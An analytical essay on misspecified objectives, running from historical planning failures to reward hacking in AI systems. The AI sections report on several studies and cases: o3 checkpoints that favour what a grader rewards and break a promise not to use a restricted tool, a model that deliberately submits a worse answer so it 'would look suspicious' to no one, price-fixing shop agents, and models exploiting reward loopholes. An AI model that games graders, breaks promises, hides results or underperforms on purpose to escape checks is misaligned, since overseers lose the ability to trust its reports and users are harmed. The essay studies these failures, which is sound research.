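Training supplies part of an agent's effective objective, so one agent can run a shop without anyone spending months on equations. This is convenient, but it means the principal writes only the other part, the instructions. A planner could find the diet program's missing salt limit by reading the list of constraints, but reading an agent's instructions doesn't reveal the habits its language model learned in training.

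Changes to an agent's instructions are also harder to test than changes to a linear program, where the shadow price of a limit shows exactly what relaxing it is worth. If an owner adds a sentence about honesty to the instructions, the agent may also negotiate less hard or explain itself at greater length. Two runs with identical instructions can differ, as they did in the beer game, so the owner needs many runs to see what effect the sentence had.

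### Learning to serve the grader

Developers now do much of their training by *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader's score is an objective function that serves as a proxy for what the developers want. A grader for programming tasks might run tests on the model's code, but code can pass the tests without doing the job. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current systems routinely do things like this, for example by writing the tests' expected answers directly into the program.

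A model may do this from habit. It may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, a more general tendency that researchers call *reward-seeking*. In one test, a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4.

Reward-seeking is usually invisible, because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, took a model and trained two copies on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. One copy read that graders reward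 one way of writing a loop in code while users prefer another. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured:

```
grader gap =   share of answers in style A, when the grader likes A and users like B
             − share of answers in style A, when the grader likes B and users like A
```

A model that follows neither preference has a gap of zero. A gap of 100 points means it always follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows users' preferences instead. The test uses two copies because documents about a style might make any model write in that style more often, and the subtraction cancels out this effect.

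The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at several stages of one reinforcement learning run. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents described a conflict between users and the developers, with no grader involved, the models' preferences changed much less over the run, so the models had not just become more obedient to authority in general.

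In a more serious test than the one on coding style, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't complete the task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
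| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had read about the grader. Its 87 percent rate of breaking promises was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so they hadn't taught it to do this. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behavior.

The method seems to measure what it should. In the summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues describe checks on models whose leanings they already knew. An open model that another group had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Three models were trained to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short programming tasks each sided most with the party it was trained to flatter.

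The versions of o3 in this run had no safety training, so they are not the product that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, and developers differ widely in how much reinforcement learning they do and on what tasks, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

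### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that nobody set out to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a population. In a simplified version, training makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its score. Suppose that a model reasons about the grader in 20 percent of its attempts, and that those attempts score 0.7 on average while the rest score 0.5:

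```
new share = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.14 / 0.54 = 26%
```

One round raises the share from 20 to 26 percent, although the grader never looked at the reasoning. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher scores, as long as it tends to occur in the same attempts. Soubki and colleagues found that their equation closely tracked how traits changed in real language models during training.

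Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures spread a trait. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A small calculation shows why. Imagine that every round of training doubles the weight of whatever approach scored well. A trick that works on only one kind of task starts with a weight of 0.01, and asking what the grader wants, which works on every task, starts at 0.0001. There are ten rounds of training:

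| | Weight of the trick on its own task | Weight of asking what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds on one kind of task | 10.24 | 0.10 |
| One round on each of ten kinds | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With one kind of task, the general approach and the trick both double ten times, so the trick stays a hundred times as common. With ten kinds, the general approach still doubles ten times but each trick doubles only once, so the general approach ends up five times as common as any of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can also start out rarer and end up more common if the training is varied enough.

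The argument assumes that what a model learns about graders on one task carries over to the next, which is an empirical question. The argument is also awkward for developers, who vary the training because they want agents that can do different jobs, such as running a shop and ordering spare parts.

Doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy, and varied training should favour it for the same reason. The two strategies lead to different behaviour only on tasks where the grader is wrong, and on those tasks reward-seeking scores higher.

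### Can an agent repair a poor objective?

Many people expect misspecification to be less of a problem with language models, because the models contain so much information about what people want. Dantzig's doctor had relied on people's common sense about salt, which a linear program lacks. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about salt. If a user asked for a filling diet of under 1,500 calories, it would almost certainly not suggest 200 bouillon cubes, and it might well ask whether the user has high blood pressure.

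Some evidence supports this view. Opus 4.8 dropped most of the deceptive tactics earlier models used in a simulation that scored only money, so scoring an agent only on profit doesn't force it to cheat. In the promise test, the late version of o3 often wrote out the conflict between honesty and finishing the task before it acted, so it had identified what the developers wanted without needing a formula for it.

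But it broke the promise when it had read that the grader rewarded finishing. Andon Labs observed the same thing in Opus 4.8's price-fixing, writing that the model was "well aware of what it is doing (and still doing it)". The hopeful argument conflates knowing what the principal would want with acting on it. These agents seem to have had the knowledge that Dantzig's program lacked, but they didn't act on it.

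Training can teach models to exploit gaps between the measured objective and the intended one. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on models trained on four games with built-in loopholes, such as a proxy score that could rise without real success or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. Højmark and colleagues warn that more safety training may only teach a reward-seeking model which situations get checked for honesty. They cite earlier work in which safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

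So an agent's understanding probably helps most with omissions like the salt limit, where nothing in its training rewards a wrong answer. A language model ordering cement would have learned that builders need strength as well as tonnage. If its training had rewarded reported tonnage, it might also have learned that weak cement was the easiest way to report more.

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret for the same reason. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, the model sides with the users against the grader and explains that graders will reward this. Reading a model's reasoning helps, but not every model states its motives there. Two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in about 30 percent of their attempts and acted to please it in about 40 percent.

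Understanding can also help an agent hide a bad result. When Dantzig's program put 500 gallons of vinegar on the menu, the error was obvious. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

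## What the cases have in common and where they differ

An AI agent that fixes prices and a cement plant that makes weak cement both raise a score in ways that harm something it doesn't measure. Some of the other plans went wrong for different reasons, and others worked.

| Case | Stated objective | Real aim | Type of error | Who noticed | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
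| Dantzig's diet | Most dry weight under 1,500 calories | Lose weight without hunger or harm | Missing limits; one wrong entry | Dantzig and his wife | About a day per fault | Caps on foods, then her own diet for him |
| U-boats off America | Tonnage sunk per boat per day | Knock Britain out of the war | Proxy ignored cargo and route | Dönitz, in part | No lasting correction | A few exceptions |
| Guns on merchant ships | Attackers shot down | Ships saved | Poor proxy | Analysts | Nearly a year | The measure |
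| Coastal Command | Share of aircraft ready to fly | Patrols that find U-boats | Poor proxy | Scientists | Months, once they studied it | Planners set the flying first |
| Paxson's bomber | Damage from one strike on a fixed budget | A force useful for many years | Short horizon; wrong forecasts | Air University staff | Before anyone built it | The Air Force kept its jets |
| Bomber bases | Lowest cost of destroying set targets | Deter war | Deterrence left out, with little effect | Wohlstetter | Four years | Nothing; the plan stood |
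| Egorov scrap quota | Tons of scrap | Furnaces supplied | Quota out of date | The plant | About a year, by one account | Unclear |
| Soviet cement | Tons produced | Concrete where builders need it | Strength and freight left out; suboptimization | Soviet specialists | More than ten years | Little |
| Aircraft spares | Fill rate, then fewest backorders | Aircraft able to fly | Loose proxy; later, wrong forecasts | RAND analysts | About 30 years for the forecasts | The measure, then the forecasts |
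| Gulf deployment | Tons landed by set dates | Supplies in units' hands | Wrong data; gaming of priority codes | Port staff and auditors | Months for the codes; tracking still poor in 2003 | Airlift quotas, later radio tags |
| Donor livers | Days of life gained within five years | Life gained, shared fairly | Short horizon; faulty predictions | A patients' charity and doctors | Ten years from warning to review | Better estimates; a new score planned |
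| AI agents in simulated shops | Money in the bank | Profit from an honest business | Omission; habits from training | The testers | By the end of each test | Some later models cheated less |

In the cases that took longest to correct, somebody had noticed the fault long before anyone fixed it. PSC Support warned about the five-year limit three years before the liver scheme began. In 1968, RAND researchers doubted the link between flying hours and repairs, almost thirty years before the Air Force stopped using it. Corrections came fastest where the person who found the fault could change the plan, as Dantzig could, or worked in the same headquarters as someone who could. Builders who received weak cement could neither change the plan nor choose another supplier.

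### Why leaving something out does damage

The most common fault in the table is an objective that omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this fault mathematically. In its model, a principal values several attributes of the world, all of which draw on the same limited resources. The agent's objective counts only some of these attributes, and the agent raises its score as far as the resources allow.

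Suppose that an aircraft can carry ten tons, made up of x tons of food and y tons of medicine, and that the value of the cargo is ln x + ln y. The natural logarithm, ln, means that each extra ton of something matters less than the one before. The objective counts only food:

| Food, which is also the score | Medicine | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
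| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first, another ton of food is worth far more than the medicine it displaces. At five tons the two are worth the same, and beyond that the added food is worth less, so the true value starts to fall. It falls without limit as the amount of medicine approaches zero. The score rises throughout, so a planner who watches only the score gets no sign that the true value is falling.

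Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the agent uses, if two conditions hold. First, any change taken far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. They also assume that more of each attribute is always better and always uses up resources, and that the agent eventually gets the highest score it can.

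The second condition matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the destination already has two tons of medicine, so that the value is ln x + ln(y + 2). An aircraft carrying one ton of food and nine of medicine now gives a value of 2.40, one carrying only food gives 3.00, and the best possible value is 3.58. In this case, an optimizer that ignores medicine entirely still leaves people better off than they were.

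The harm may also not appear until the agent can produce what the objective counts without producing what it omits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes this point about a future AI that maximizes one part of what people consume and ignores another that they need to survive. People get both as long as no technology can produce the first without the second. The Soviet cement industry went through a mild version of this change in 1936, when the decree on additives let plants increase their tonnage without making correspondingly more of the cement that builders wanted.

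One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is to make the agent leave every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged. If the aircraft holds one ton of food, five of medicine and four tons of empty space, the agent can fill the space with food and double the true value from 1.61 to 3.22. But if the aircraft is already full, with nine tons of medicine, the agent can't change anything. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to protect.

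The other remedy is for the principal to keep revising the objective. At each review, the principal names the attributes for which a little more of the scarce resource would do the most good. With one ton of food aboard, the principal names food. At five tons, more food and more medicine would do equal good, and the principal stops the agent. This works only if the agent moves slowly relative to how often the principal reviews it, wastes nothing and doesn't interfere with the principal's power to change its instructions. If the agent might throw out tons of medicine for a trivial gain in food, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Anne Dantzig reviewed the menus in this way, and each menu covered only a small step.

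The two remedies work better together. The process converges on the best possible state if each new objective includes the attributes where the resource would do the most and the least good, and the agent holds all the others constant. The principal still has to know, at every review, how much each attribute matters.

### Agents that partly share the aim

The agent in this model cares only about its score, which is a fair description of a linear program but not of most employees. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, let the agent care about the real aim as well. They build on a result that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991, that people shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an agent with limited effort gives each kind of work a weight:

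```
measured work:     λ × reward  +  (1 − λ) × true value
unmeasured work:                  (1 − λ) × true value
```

Here λ is the share of the agent's behaviour that the score drives. Whenever λ is above zero, the agent does less than the ideal amount of unmeasured work, or at best the same. Wang and Huang conclude that developers can't fully remove this distortion by fixing faults one at a time, because no evaluation covers everything that matters.

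The distortion may still be small. The cement industry's shipping staff had no financial reason to keep hauls short, yet their schedules were close to the best possible. The size of the distortion depends on λ. Suppose an agent divides ten hours between two kinds of work, only one of which is measured. Each produces value equal to the square root of the hours spent on it, and the reward for the measured work equals its true value. The ideal split is five hours each. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends eight hours on the measured work and two on the other, and loses 5 percent of the possible value. With λ at 0.9, it spends only about six minutes on the unmeasured work and loses 23 percent.

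*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI's objective to an employment contract, which can't list everything an employee should or shouldn't do. People fill the gaps partly with their community's norms about what is wrong, and the comparison suggests that AI systems will need to do the same. Language models have learned much about these norms, but the price-fixing agents fixed prices even though they recognized what they were doing.

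Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If 40 percent of pairs interact, ten tools give 28 things to check, counting the tools themselves, and twenty give 96. A developer who can run two checks per tool covers 71 percent of the first list and 42 percent of the second. This calculation counts every interaction equally, so it exaggerates the danger if most of them hardly matter. Work that improves a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one, which reduces the distortion.

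### When a harder push stays harmless

An inaccurate score doesn't always lead to a bad choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every option. If reports had overstated the yield of every hunting area by 50 tons per boat per day, Dönitz would still have sent his boats to the same place.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the score as the sum of the goal and an error. If both follow a bell curve, then among options with very high scores the average gain in the goal per extra point of score is:

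```
(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)
```

In this formula, a is the variance of the goal (how widely it differs between options), b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, 80 percent of each extra point of score is a gain in the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the goal keeps rising, even though the score becomes useless for telling the very best options apart.

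They assume that the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more, and tends to be largest where the goal is low, the same formula can give a negative result. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point. The cement target was somewhat like this, because a plant earned extra tons by making the cement weaker.

Errors that are occasionally enormous, which statisticians call *heavy-tailed*, are more dangerous than errors that follow a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied language models trained on an imperfect score with a penalty for straying from their original behaviour. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than before training. The scoring systems they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that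 future ones might not. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a case in which the largest errors coincide with the lowest values of the goal, so selecting for the score drives the goal towards zero. Dantzig's vinegar entry was a single error large enough to outweigh every real difference between foods.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, examine the common practice of having a model write several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. They prove that as the number of answers grows, true quality must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In one of their experiments, the score was wrong only for the top 5 percent of answers. With about 50 answers or more to choose from, a suitably softened preference for high scores gave 10 percent better true quality than always taking the top-scoring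 answer. Finding the right degree of softening requires a sample of answers whose true quality is known, much as the wartime analysts needed records of which ships had survived.

The method of search also affects how much harm a wrong score does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified setting for reinforcement learning, that a wrong score has little effect if the model almost never gives the answer being scored. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because it stops the model from settling for mediocre answers. A linear program has no such protection against errors in scoring unlikely options, because it finds the best-scoring plan among all those allowed, even if that plan includes 500 gallons of vinegar.

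A more capable agent may find options that a weaker one would miss. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI that runs an electricity grid's software and has to minimize outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes does worse than one acting at random, unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information. A less capable agent can improve on the starting point even with a crude objective, as in the first half of the cargo example.

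The proof by Marklund and colleagues assumes that the value of each outcome, or of each group of similar outcomes, is unrelated to the value of the rest. Under that assumption, an agent can't infer from people's dislike of blackouts that they also dislike burst dams. Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalizing between similar outcomes would help enough, but language models can also infer a lot about how people value quite different outcomes. The proof supports the claim that capability can make a poor objective more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of how much a designer would have to write down.

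### Which cases fit the theory

The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, but its *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) recorded a concern about whether the results apply to real settings. Of the cases here, Soviet cement matches those results most closely. Tonnage, strength and short hauls competed for the same materials and money, but the target counted only tonnage, and strength suffered. Coastal Command's squadrons also fit, because an aircraft that stays ready all day can't also be out on patrol.

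The liver scheme matches the model's structure, because years of life within the five-year limit compete with later years for the same organs. But the model's prediction of ever-greater loss doesn't apply. The scheme chooses among patients suitable for a particular liver, so it can't move to ever more extreme options, and every choice still gives somebody a transplant.

Paxson's bomber study is a mixed case. It counted only one strike, so its objective left out the value of aircraft that return, which is the kind of omission the model describes. Its budget was also wrong, but that was a forecasting error. Dönitz's score left out cargo and route, but this was probably not the main reason for his defeat, because he had so few boats that a better score probably wouldn't have won the campaign.

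The Egorov plant doesn't fit the pattern, because the fault was in the quota. Its cutting plan left out the value of scrap, but including that value would not have changed the plan. In the Gulf, scoring plans by tons landed did some harm, but much of the trouble came from badly labelled containers and inflated priority codes.

Other mechanisms account for some of these exceptions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished:

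- In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest score also selects for luck. The best of several AI planning tools in an Air Force trial may owe part of its lead to chance.
- In the *extremal* variant, a measure fails at values far outside the usual range, as dry weight did at two pounds of bran.
- In the *causal* variant, raising the measure doesn't produce the result that usually goes with it. Keeping aircraft on the ground makes more of them ready but finds no U-boats.
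- In the *adversarial* variant, people with aims of their own exploit the measure, as with the priority codes.

Suboptimization needs a separate explanation, because the model has a single agent. In *Inadequacy of Cost Per “Kill” as Measure of Effectiveness*, Walsh (1957) accepted cost per kill as a suitable test for air defences that don't affect each other, but warned that it can mislead when they do. For example, if anti-aircraft guns force bombers up to where fighters can catch them, the fighters get the kills and the guns look like a waste of money. Each team's count is complete, but neither measures what the guns add to the whole defence.

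### Comparing the correctives

Changing the measure gave the most lasting improvement where it was possible. Counting ships saved instead of aircraft shot down settled the argument over guns, and counting backorders improved the choice of spare parts. But changing the measure requires evidence about the real aim and someone with the authority to act on it. A new measure can also keep part of the old fault. Measuring cement in strength-adjusted tons, for example, would still have left out freight. And moving to a measure even closer to the real aim can bring only a tiny gain, as it would have for the F-111's parts.

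A planner needs to know less to set a limit. In the cargo example, requiring at least four tons of medicine gives a true value of 3.18, almost the best possible, and any minimum between three and seven tons gives at least 3.04. The planner needs only a rough idea of how much medicine is enough, not what a ton of it is worth in food. But somebody still has to think of including medicine. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that AI systems should treat some aims, such as legality, consent and not deceiving people, as limits that rule out actions before any ranking begins. That suits the price-fixing case, because an owner doesn't want an agent to weigh a crime against the profit from it. Limits can also be badly chosen, like the scrap quota, which would have made the plant waste metal.

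Field trials can reveal faults that nobody thought to list. No. 502 Squadron's trial showed how much flying the old serviceability target had prevented, and Coronet Warrior revealed repair queues that the model had left out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs testing under the pressure it will face in use, because a good correlation in past data doesn't establish that maximizing the proxy will help. The outer zone's advantage in sightings, for example, shrank once more patrol aircraft flew there. But a trial covers only the conditions its organizers create, and peacetime flying didn't prepare forecasters for the altitudes and sortie lengths of the Gulf War.

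People can correct an optimizer most quickly by refusing its output, but refusals are also the hardest corrections to judge. Anne Dantzig was right to refuse the bran, and the Air Force was right to distrust the spare parts requirement that the flying-hours rule produced. Gosplan was just as firm in refusing Kantorovich's prices, largely for ideological reasons. The Air Force had a sound argument about repeated strikes when it turned down Paxson's turboprop, but it had also already ordered jets. A refusal carries more weight if the person refusing must give a reason that others can check.

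The outcome also depends on who makes the final decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963) quotes a complaint that the Pentagon's analysts seemed to be working above the professional military instead of advising them. The analysts could reply that commanders had defended poor measures in the past. Either group can be wrong, so a plan is safer if each can make the other explain its reasoning.

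Price signals work without anyone having to read the whole plan. They are most useful against suboptimization, as with McKean's charge for idle trucks. But prices have to reflect scarcity, and most Soviet prices did not. The people who pay them also have to care about the expense, which zonal pricing for cement did not ensure. Where prices are unreliable, giving each user a fixed share of the resource can serve some of the same purpose, as Central Command's allotments of airlift space did.

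Appeals draw on what the people affected by a decision know. The liver scheme had no appeals process, but one could have brought out facts that the formula ignores, such as constant itching. Appeals do little for people who don't know that a formula has put them at a disadvantage, and when organs are scarce, one patient's successful appeal makes another wait longer. Many similar appeals can point to a fault in the formula, so their main value may be in getting it changed.

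### Which cases get recorded

The table can't show how often objectives go wrong, because failures make better stories and so get written about more often than plans that worked. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 plans fail, and people write up 40 percent of the failures but only 2 percent of the successes. That gives 20 accounts of failure and 19 of success, so a reader would think about half of all plans fail when the true figure is 5 percent. Collections of AI systems that exploited their objectives have the same weakness, since they leave out the systems that worked as intended. Marklund and colleagues write that most examples in earlier research were harmless.

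Accounts of successes have their own bias, because the people who built a system often write its history. Dantzig described the confusion that linear programming replaced, DART's developers reported the time it saved, and several of the liver scheme's designers took part in the study of its results. These accounts may all be accurate, but the people who wrote them had reasons to look for favorable results.

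Some failures also go unrecorded because nobody looks for them. After heavy losses in the autumn of 1942, Blackett's analysts at the Admiralty searched for quick ways to protect Atlantic shipping, according to an account quoted in the blog post *May 1943* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2020). They re-examined how the Navy organized its convoys. Two years of records showed that convoys of fewer than forty ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 percent of them, while larger convoys averaged 54 and lost 1.1 percent, according to the popular history site Weapons and Warfare. The average large convoy therefore lost about 0.6 ships and the average small one about 0.8, even though the large one had 22 more ships.

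Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist larger convoys, so his group gathered more evidence before proposing them. The records had been accumulating for two years, but the analysts might not have examined them for this purpose without the losses of that autumn. Other organizations may have kept poor rules for decades because nothing went badly enough to make anyone look for better ones.

Studies that examine every decision of a given kind avoid much of this bias. Soviet critics picked out cement trains passing each other in opposite directions, but the linear program covering half a year of rail shipments showed that little could be saved there. The strength of the cement was a larger source of waste, but it made a less striking story.
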